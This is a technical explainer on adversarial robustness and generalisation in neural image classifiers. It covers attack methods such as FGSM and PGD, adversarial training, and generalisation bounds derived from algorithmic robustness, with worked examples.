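# Adversarial Robustness and Generalisation in Neural Networks

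## What do robustness and generalisation mean for a neural network?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Generalisation is its ability to give correct answers on data not used in its training. Most research on how the two relate concerns neural networks that classify images. A neural network is a layered function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them.

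Networks trained to resist attack usually classify ordinary pictures less accurately. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy across 186 published models. The loss may be surprising, since a network that keeps its answer when a picture changes imperceptibly has presumably learned something real about what the picture shows. Researchers disagree about why it happens and whether it has to, partly because they don't all mean the same quantities by "robustness" and "generalisation".

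### Loss, error and the generalisation gap

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and gives each possible label a probability. Its answer is the label with the highest one. Training needs examples whose correct label y is known, and a loss function ℓ that scores each answer, with low numbers for good ones. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples, which Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat as the energy of a physical system. With w for the weights and f for the network, it is

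$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The standard training method is gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats, normally using a small random batch of examples at each step.

Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that the developers kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the two sets. A small gap does not make a network accurate, since one that is right on 60% of its training data and 59% of its test data is still a poor classifier. Most users care mainly about clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that a network classifies correctly.

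### Adversarial examples and threat models

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and several co-authors reported that accurate image classifiers misclassify some pictures that are almost identical to ones they classify correctly. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. It can be written as x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is a small change that makes the network's answer wrong without changing the true label.

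The threat model defines "small" by specifying which changes an attacker may make. The two most common definitions use an L-infinity limit or an L2 limit. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker may change every input value, but none by more than ε. Under an L2 limit of ε, the attacker may distribute the changes in any way, provided that their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust models. The leaderboard uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, its L-infinity limit is 4/255.

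Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values. Moving all of them by eight steps produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, far outside the L2 limit. Under the L2 limit, however, an attacker could shift a single value by half its range. A network can be robust under one limit but not the other, so a robustness figure means little without its threat model. Both limits also exclude some changes that a person would regard as small, such as rotating a picture by a few degrees. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness within these limits as necessary but not sufficient.

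### How attacks find a harmful change

The simplest attack follows from calculus. For a small δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all input values, of the change in that value times the slope of the loss in it. If each change can be at most ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

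$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x), y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), though crude, works because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a linear score has n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the right direction can change the score by εmn. Because this effect grows in proportion to n, changes too small to see can greatly alter the score when there are many inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

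Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the method moves the point back to the nearest place inside it. With α for the step size and Π for the move back, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big[x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x^t), y)\big)\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a network still classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. A successful attack proves that an example is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can greatly overestimate it.

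Projected gradient descent (PGD) has often failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the slope of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. They divided all of one published model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and PGD began to work.

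Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the examples that survived the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its slopes. Across more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that AutoAttack is now the default test.

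### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the input changes. For a finite training set it reads

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

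The attacker maximises the loss by finding the worst permitted change to each example while the weights are held fixed, and the developer chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. In practice, the computer runs PGD on each example in a batch, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, and repeats with the next batch. The attacks have to be recomputed each time because the weights have changed. Ten steps of PGD add ten gradient computations to each adjustment, so the procedure takes much more computation than ordinary training.

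If the true maximum loss for an example is small, no permitted attack on it can do much harm. PGD only approximates that maximum, so it cannot guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that a search of this kind is unlikely to find a much more harmful change to an image, though they accept that one could exist.

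"Robust" here always means robust to an attacker who alters inputs. In Xu and Mannor's theory of generalisation, by contrast, a learning algorithm is robust if the model it produces has a similar loss on a training example and on any test example that resembles it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether adversarial training helps generalisation may have any of these in mind:

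- Does it narrow the gap between training and test performance on clean data?
- Does it raise clean accuracy?
- Does the robustness that a network shows on its training data carry over to new data?

The answers can come apart completely. In the table, which uses invented figures, an ordinary network stands beside two adversarially trained ones.

| | Ordinary | Robust A | Robust B |
|---|---|---|---|
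| Clean accuracy on training data | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy on test data | 93% | 86% | 94% |
| Generalisation gap | 5 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy under attack, training data | 0% | 85% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack, test data | 0% | 48% | 37% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 0 points | 37 points | 3 points |

Network A has a narrower clean gap than the ordinary network, but it is seven points less accurate and loses much of its robustness on new data. Network B has a wider clean gap and slightly better clean accuracy, and it keeps nearly all its robustness on new data. A is still the better choice for someone who expects attacks, because it withstands them on 48% of new examples, compared with 37% for B. The ordinary network has no robust gap because it isn't robust even on its training data. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*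 (Li and Li, 2023) makes the same point about a network that guesses at random.

Real networks often look like A. In a CIFAR-10 training run that Li and Li reproduce, clean test accuracy is above 80% while robust test accuracy is about 50%. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a network that withstood attacks on 84% of its training examples and 43% of its test examples. Its robust gap was therefore 41 points, whereas they report an ordinary gap of under 10 points after standard training.

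Part of the robust gap appears late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on four image datasets that continued training seriously harms robust performance on test data. Robust accuracy on the test set peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting is more severe when larger changes are permitted and comparatively mild at 2/255.

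### Changing the weights instead of the inputs

One can also ask how a network responds to a change in its weights. Unlike an input change δ, which affects one example, a weight change v affects the network's answers on all examples. Usually no attacker is involved, and the aim is to learn how precisely training had to set the weights for the network to work. As with inputs, the change may be random or the worst possible within a limit. Wu and colleagues set the limit for each layer as a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, because a change that is small relative to one layer's weights could be large relative to another's.

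The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, the loss there is its height, and training moves downhill. Researchers can't plot the whole landscape for millions of weights, so they plot slices by moving the weights w a distance α along a direction d and recording the loss L(w + αd). The height can be the loss on clean inputs or the loss under attack, and the two landscapes can have different shapes.

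A solution is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move slightly, and sharp if it rises a lot. Sepp Hochreiter and a co-author argued in 1997 that flat solutions generalise better. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts this history and later objections. The intuition is that the loss surface for test data is slightly shifted from the one for training data, and a small shift raises the loss little at a flat solution but can raise it a lot at a sharp one. This is a heuristic, and Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) concede in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that flatness has no precise definition.

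The most common measure of sharpness uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change v in the weights raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. The loss rises most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ, where a step of length r adds about ½λr². With λ = 2, a step of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss; with λ = 200, it adds 1. For a million weights the matrix would have a trillion entries, but Yao and colleagues avoid storing it by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, which gradually turns towards that eigenvector. Huang and Deng report that trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, so the loss rises steeply in a few directions and barely changes in most others.

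Huang and Deng also report a problem with this measure, which is that rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a network with positive weights a and b outputs b·max(0, ax) and is trained with squared loss on the single example x = 1 with target 1. Any pair with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly, and all these pairs give the same output for every input. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for a = b = 1 and about 200 for a = 10 and b = 0.1.

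### A linear example

Both sorts of change are easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two inputs. This one outputs +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative, with w = (2, −1). The example x = (1, 0.5) has the true label y = 1. Its margin, y(w·x), is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the output is correct as long as the margin stays above zero.

Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker's best change is to lower the first input by ε, because its weight is positive, and raise the second by ε, because its weight is negative. The margin falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM finds exactly this change because its linear approximation is exact for a linear classifier. With ε = 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 0.9) and the margin falls to 0.3. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5. With ε = 0.6, the input becomes (0.4, 1.1), the margin is −0.3 and the label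 flips. Under an L2 limit, the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is about 2.24, so the label holds until ε reaches about 0.67.

If we instead keep the input fixed and change the weights by 10% of their Euclidean length, or about 0.224, the worst change points in the opposite direction to x. This change is v = (−0.2, −0.1), which turns the weights into (1.8, −1.1) and lowers the margin by 0.25, to 1.25.

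The damage from a weight change depends on the input. Take a second example, x = (3, 4.5), again with y = 1. Its margin is also 1.5. The damage from an input change depends on the weights, which are the same as before, so the attacker again needs an ε of more than 0.5 to flip the label. But this input is nearly five times as long as the first, so the worst 10% change to the weights lowers its margin by 1.21 instead of 0.25.

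## Does a robust learning algorithm generalise better?

The linear classifier's prediction above stayed the same as long as the input moved less than a certain distance. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that a similar property limits the generalisation gap. If a model's loss on each training example is close to its loss on similar examples, and there is enough training data, then its average loss on new data is close to its training loss. For photographs, however, this guarantee requires more training examples than anyone could collect.

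The idea comes from robust optimisation, which picks the decision that does best in the worst case when the data are uncertain. Xu and co-authors had already shown that two standard methods, the support vector machine (a classifier) and the lasso (a form of linear regression), in effect minimise the training loss under the worst permitted change to the training data. Adversarial training has the same min–max form.

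### Similar loss within a cell

Write z = (x, y) for an input with its label, s for a training set of n examples, and ℓ(A_s, z) for the loss on z of the model that algorithm A learns from s. Now divide the space of all possible examples into K cells that do not overlap. The algorithm is (K, ε(s))-robust if, for every training example s_j and every possible example z,

$$s_j, z \in C_i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \big|\ell(A_s, s_j) - \ell(A_s, z)\big| \le \varepsilon(s).$$

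The model's loss on a training example must be within ε(s) of its loss on any other point that could occur in the same cell. Cells without training examples are unconstrained. The quantity ε(s) is an amount of loss and is unrelated to the attacker's limit ε. It may depend on the training set, but the cells must be chosen before seeing the data.

Small cells make ε(s) small because the members of each cell are similar, but it takes many small cells to cover the space. The theorem's bound increases with both ε(s) and the number of cells.

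### The bound and its proof

Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from one source and that the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, a (K, ε(s))-robust algorithm satisfies

$$\big|L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon(s) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where L_new is the model's expected loss on a new example and L_train its average loss on the training set. Call the part with the square root the sampling term.

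The training loss can mislead in two ways. Within a cell, the model may do worse on new examples than on the training examples, and the training set may also contain too many examples from easy cells and too few from hard ones. To separate these effects, let μ_i be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, n_i the number of training examples there, and a_i the model's average loss on new examples from that cell. The expected loss is the sum of μ_i a_i. Adding and subtracting the sum of (n_i/n)a_i gives

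$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}} = \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{n}\,a_i - L_{\text{train}}\Big] + \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\Big(\mu_i - \frac{n_i}{n}\Big).$$

The bracket compares each training example's loss with the average loss on new examples from the same cell. Each such difference is at most ε(s) by the definition of robustness, so their average is too. The remaining sum is at most M times the total error in the cell shares, Σ|μ_i − n_i/n|.

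That total error is a matter of pure chance, like the error in estimating the odds of a K-sided die from n rolls. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality controls it:

$$\Pr\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{n_i}{n}-\mu_i\Big| \ge \lambda\Big\} \le 2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}.$$

The factor 2^K is the number of possible groups of cells. The total error is twice the largest amount by which any group's observed frequency exceeds its true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, the probability that a given group has an excess of at least λ/2 is at most e^(−nλ²/2). Adding these probabilities over all the groups gives the inequality. Setting its right-hand side equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

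An invented case with three cells shows how much the bound gives away.

| Cell | Share of training data | True probability | Average loss, training examples | Average loss, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The training loss is 0.158 and the expected loss is 0.230, a gap of 0.072. Differences within cells account for 0.022 of the gap and the wrong shares for the other 0.050. But the proof applies the worst within-cell difference, which is at least 0.1, to every cell, and it assumes the maximum loss, M, wherever a share is wrong. With M = 1, the bound is at least 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, more than four times the true gap.

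The proof needs independent examples, but the approach also works for some kinds of dependent data. Xu and Mannor cover training data from a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before, but the sampling term then shrinks with the fourth root of n instead of the square root. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the theorem to predictions about the nodes and links of a graph, where examples depend on one another. Its bound involves the smallest number of groups the examples can be sorted into so that no two dependent ones share a group.

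### A classifier with a margin

A two-label classifier has margin γ if its answer at each training input stays the same everywhere within distance γ of that input. We count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. If we divide the input space into regions less than γ across and split each region into two cells, one per label, then a training example and any other example in its cell have the same label and get the same answer from the classifier. The loss is therefore the same on both, so ε(s) = 0 and only the sampling term remains.

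Suppose the inputs are points in a unit square and the margin is 0.1, with distance measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. A hundred squares of side 0.1 cover the space, which makes 200 cells when each square is counted once for each of two labels. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.075, so a classifier that errs on 1% of its training data has, with 95% confidence, a true error of at most 8.5%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input coordinates grows.

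| Coordinates per input | Cells | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2.35 |

Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so with five coordinates the bound excludes nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

In this example, the cells must be fixed before training, but the margin is known only afterwards. Xu and Mannor deal with this by choosing one partition for every K in advance and allowing each a failure probability of δ/(K(K+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so the bound holds for all K at once and the best K can be chosen after training. In the unit square, this raises the sampling term only from 0.075 to 0.078.

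A more serious problem is that real classifiers usually have some training examples close to the boundary. An algorithm is pseudo-robust if the condition on the loss holds for n̂ of the n training examples. If q is the share of the training set for which it fails, the bound on the gap becomes

$$(1-q)\,\varepsilon(s) + qM + \text{sampling term}.$$

Each exception counts as if its loss could be wrong by the full M. If 1,000 of the 50,000 points in the square lie too near the boundary, the bound rises by 0.02, to 0.095. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses the same technique for networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model. Inputs to these networks can be arbitrarily large, and the analysis treats those outside a chosen bounded region as exceptions.

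Pseudo-robustness also connects the theory with adversarial training. Suppose an adversarially trained network withstands every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 on 84% of its training images, roughly the training figure that Wu and colleagues measured for one network. Each of those images has a margin of at least 8/255, so the network is pseudo-robust with n̂ = 0.84n and ε(s) = 0. Adversarial training has directly produced the property that the theorem requires. Whether the resulting bound is useful depends on the number of cells.

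### Is robustness necessary for generalisation?

By the theorem, robustness is sufficient for a small gap. Xu and Mannor also proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust, where "generalises" means that the expected loss does not exceed the training loss in the limit. Weak robustness is a much weaker property that compares whole datasets without using cells. It requires that, for each n, there is a collection of possible test sets of size n. A random test set must belong to this collection with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, and the model's average loss on even the worst test set in the collection may exceed its training loss only by an amount that approaches 0.

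The proof has two parts. If the algorithm is weakly robust, test sets in the collection add almost nothing to the gap between expected and training loss, and the other test sets are too rare to matter because the loss cannot exceed M. If the algorithm is not weakly robust, then for infinitely many n, a test set's average loss exceeds the training loss by some fixed amount with at least some fixed probability. The average loss on a large test set is nearly always close to the expected loss, so the expected loss must exceed the training loss too.

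Xu and Mannor conclude that robustness is a fundamental property for learning algorithms to work. The theorem seems too weak to support this conclusion. Weak robustness removes the cells, which leaves no notion of similar examples, and it comes close to restating generalisation in terms of large test sets. The theorem certainly doesn't imply that a network must resist attacks to generalise, and ordinary image classifiers generalise without doing so. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) similarly point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that, under the original definition, a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm.

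### A small gap can hide a large error

The theorem bounds the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data, but both can be high. For example, a classifier could ignore its input and label every CIFAR-10 picture a cat. With one cell for each of the ten labels, its loss is constant within each cell, so ε(s) = 0 with K = 10. For 50,000 training images, the sampling term is 0.02. The theorem therefore guarantees that the classifier's error on new pictures is within two percentage points of its training error, which is 90%. Making a model less sensitive to its inputs helps overall only if its training loss stays low.

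A second limitation concerns where the model has to be robust. Adversarial training controls the loss in a ball around each training example, so the balls change with the training set, whereas the theorem's cells are fixed. Xu and Mannor connect the two by covering the whole space with cells at most γ across, so that any cell containing a training example lies inside the ball of radius γ around that example. If the loss changes by at most ε(s) within each ball, the algorithm is therefore robust in their sense. But K is then the number of cells needed to cover the whole space, including the parts with no training examples.

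This limitation is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label within γ of each training image and a wrong label everywhere else. It withstands every attack of size γ on its training data, but if new images all lie further than γ from the training images, it misclassifies them all. The theorem still holds because the new images fall in cells without training examples, and the sampling term is large enough to allow for that. Xu and Mannor left open whether a useful bound could exist for partitions that adapt to the training set.

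The clean gap is also distinct from the robust gap. The definition could use the loss under attack instead of the clean loss, but the condition would then be harder to meet. An image exactly 8/255 from the decision boundary withstands attacks of just under that size, while a neighbour slightly closer to the boundary does not. The loss under attack can therefore jump within a cell even where the clean loss is constant. A network would need a margin wider than the attacker's limit for this argument to show that its robustness generalises.

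### How many cells does an image need?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term stays below 0.1 only if K is at most 356, and below 1 only if K is at most about 36,000. A sampling term of 0.1 therefore requires roughly 139 training examples per cell.

Halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 values gives 2^3,072 cells, or about 10^925, before any split by label. The 50,000 images are enough for halving eight of these ranges, which makes 256 cells. If each of the ten labels needs its own cells, the images are enough for halving only five ranges.

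Even halving every axis would leave the cells far too coarse. Two pictures in the same cell could differ by nearly half the brightness range at every pixel, and no realistic classifier treats all such pictures alike. A margin of 8/255 requires cutting each axis into 32 intervals, which gives about 10^4,624 cells.

Xu and Mannor analyse how limits on the weights constrain a network with d layers. Suppose the absolute weights coming into each unit sum to at most α, and the function each unit applies magnifies differences by at most β. One layer then magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most αβ, and d layers by at most (αβ)^d. The absolute error of the output therefore changes by at most (1 + (αβ)^d) times the distance between two examples, where the 1 allows for a change in the label. This bound does not depend on the number of units per layer, but it grows exponentially with depth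 when αβ is greater than 1. For ten layers with α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 1,025, and keeping ε(s) below 0.1 requires cells about 0.0001 wide. Than and colleagues cite a factor of the order of 10^40 for VGG-19, an image network.

### Counting only the occupied cells

For a fixed K, the dependence on √K cannot improve in general, although it seems wasteful to count all of these cells when most contain visual noise that no camera would ever record. If K cells are equally likely, the share of training examples in each is typically off by about 1/√(nK), and these K errors add up to about √(K/n). Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* that growth with √K is unavoidable in the worst case, refuting an earlier paper that claimed otherwise.

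Real data need not be the worst case. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced K with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training example. Their sampling term is

$$\zeta\left((\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where ζ is the largest loss that the learned model has on any example. The total number of cells now matters only through its logarithm.

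The main step in the proof is to bound the total probability of the empty cells, because estimating them one by one would bring √K back. All the cell probabilities sum to 1, so the empty cells' total is 1 minus the occupied cells' total. It is therefore enough to show that the occupied cells are not much less likely than their training shares suggest. If the cell probabilities fall off exponentially when sorted from largest to smallest, T grows only like a power of ln n, however large K is.

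The new term is sometimes larger than the old one. In the unit square, with all 200 cells occupied, the new term is 0.53 and the old one is 0.075. The new term is smaller when the data occupy few of the cells. With five coordinates and 200,000 cells, of which the training data occupy 100, it is 0.49, compared with 2.35 for the old term.

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted cells on seven image datasets, using cells 0.1 wide, and found T extremely small compared with K in all of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on CIFAR-10 such a partition has 10^3,072 cells, while T cannot exceed the number of training images. For the bound to be useful, T times ln(2K/δ) must be small compared with n. If the loss can reach 1, the new term drops below 1 only when that product is less than about 11% of n. For CIFAR-10 with every axis halved, ln(2K/δ) is about 2,133, so the training images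 can occupy at most two cells. If the cells separate the ten labels, the images occupy at least ten. With cells 0.1 wide, the term exceeds 1 even if every training image falls in the same cell.

Coarser partitions make the sampling term small but ε(s) large. One experiment reduced each picture to three random weighted averages of its pixels and divided the space of these averages into cells. The pictures occupied fewer than 30 cells, which for 60,000 images brings the sampling term below 0.2. But the random weights are all positive, so each average is close to the picture's overall brightness. A cell therefore contains pictures that are about equally bright, whatever they show, and a network that misclassifies some of them and not others has an ε(s) of 1. The experiments compare only K with T, on the grounds that ε(s) is the same in the old bound and the new one, so they don't measure how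 much the coarser partition increases ε(s).

### Results on trained networks

Than and colleagues examined ε(s) itself. When the loss is 0 or 1, ε(s) equals 1 if any occupied cell contains a training example that the network gets right and another possible example that it gets wrong. The bound is then vacuous, however good the network is. They argue that if the classes overlap, this happens under every partition, even for the Bayes classifier, which is the best possible classifier.

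That claim is too strong, because its proof relies on cells that contain more than one label. Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 0 otherwise. The best classifier always answers 1. With one cell per label, its loss is 0 throughout one cell and 1 throughout the other, so ε(s) = 0. The claim is still reasonable in practice, since the decision boundary of a real network almost certainly cuts through some occupied cell.

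Their first remedy replaces the single worst value with an average over cells, Σ(n_i/n)ε_i, where ε_i is the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in cell i. When the loss is 0 or 1, this average is the share of training examples in cells that contain both losses, which amounts to Xu and Mannor's pseudo-robust bound in different notation. Two less strict versions use the average difference in each cell or the average loss a_i.

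They computed all of these for 20 published ImageNet networks, using about 1.28 million training images and 10,000 cells. Each cell contains the images nearest to one randomly chosen validation image. Three of the networks show the range of the results.

| Network | Test error | Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound | Worst difference per cell | Average difference per cell | Average loss per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
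| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Using the worst difference in each cell hardly helps, as the bound stays above 1 for all 20 networks. For ResNet152 V2, more than 99% of the training images lie in cells with mixed results. Than and colleagues read this as a sign that the networks generalise well despite being highly prone to attack, and they conjecture that a few vulnerable regions do little harm to generalisation. The conjecture may be right, but these cells are a poor test of it, because nobody attacked the networks and each cell contains an average of about 128 training images, which can look quite different from one another.

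The two gentler bounds are below 1 for every network. However, Than and colleagues had to estimate the quantities in them from 50,000 held-out validation images, and they acknowledge that the result is therefore only empirical. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those images alone could give a far better guarantee. The error on 50,000 independent images understates the true error by more than 0.7 percentage points at most 1% of the time. With 99% confidence, the true error of ResNet152 V2 would then be no more than about 18.4%, compared with 46.8% from the best of the new bounds.

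*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) removes the robustness term altogether. Its formula needs only the training error and the number of training images in each cell. For 30 ImageNet networks, with the best of three partitions into 200 cells, its upper limits on the true error range from 30% to 46%.

These limits cannot be valid guarantees for trained networks. For a given partition and training set, the formula adds the same amount to every model's training error, here 26.5 points. A lookup table that stores the training labels and gives a wrong answer for every other image has zero training error, so the formula puts its true error at 26.5% at most, but its true error is about 100%. One step of the proof holds the model fixed and treats the training images as fresh random draws, which is wrong once the model depends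 on them. Xu and Mannor's theorem avoids this error because ε(s) equals 1 for the lookup table.

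## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Xu and Mannor's theorem does not establish whether robustness to attack lowers clean accuracy. Limited data and imperfect training methods can cause losses in accuracy that more data and better methods would avoid. To see whether any loss is unavoidable, we can consider a developer who has unlimited data and can choose any classifier.

On some tasks, a developer has to choose between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Nobody has settled whether classifying photographs is such a task. The answer depends on whether an attacker's small changes can destroy information about the label that the rest of the picture does not supply.

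### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

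Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. A change of 0.06 is small compared with the random variation in each feature, and it cannot reverse the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

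No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against any attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so robust accuracy is at most 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, 19% for one with 99%, and 1.9% for one with 99.9%.

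The proof relies on the attack giving the weak features of a +1 example the same distribution as those of an unaltered −1 example, so that only x₁ still carries information about the label. Inputs with x₁ = +1 and weak features from the −1 distribution make up a share p of attacked +1 examples and a share 1 − p of unaltered −1 examples. When the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, it is right about the attacked examples and wrong about the unaltered ones, so it gains p/(1 − p) times as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy. For inputs with x₁ = −1, the ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is no larger. The same reasoning applies with the classes swapped, and since the total loss of clean accuracy is at most δ, the limit follows.

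More data would not help, because the proof holds even when the classifier is chosen with perfect knowledge of the distribution. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) instead analyses losses due to finite data.

Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a support vector machine with η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the loss under attack makes both accuracies equal to p. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Zhao (2026) concludes more generally in *From Approximation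 to Emergence* that a robust classifier can rely only on features that stay predictive after the permitted change.

The theorem requires p to be below 1, because a perfect strong feature would make the weak ones unnecessary. It also requires an attacker who can give the weak features the distribution of the wrong class. If ε is η/2 instead of 2η, the attacker only halves the average's expected value, and the averaging classifier still gets 93% of attacked examples right.

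### Errors near the decision boundary

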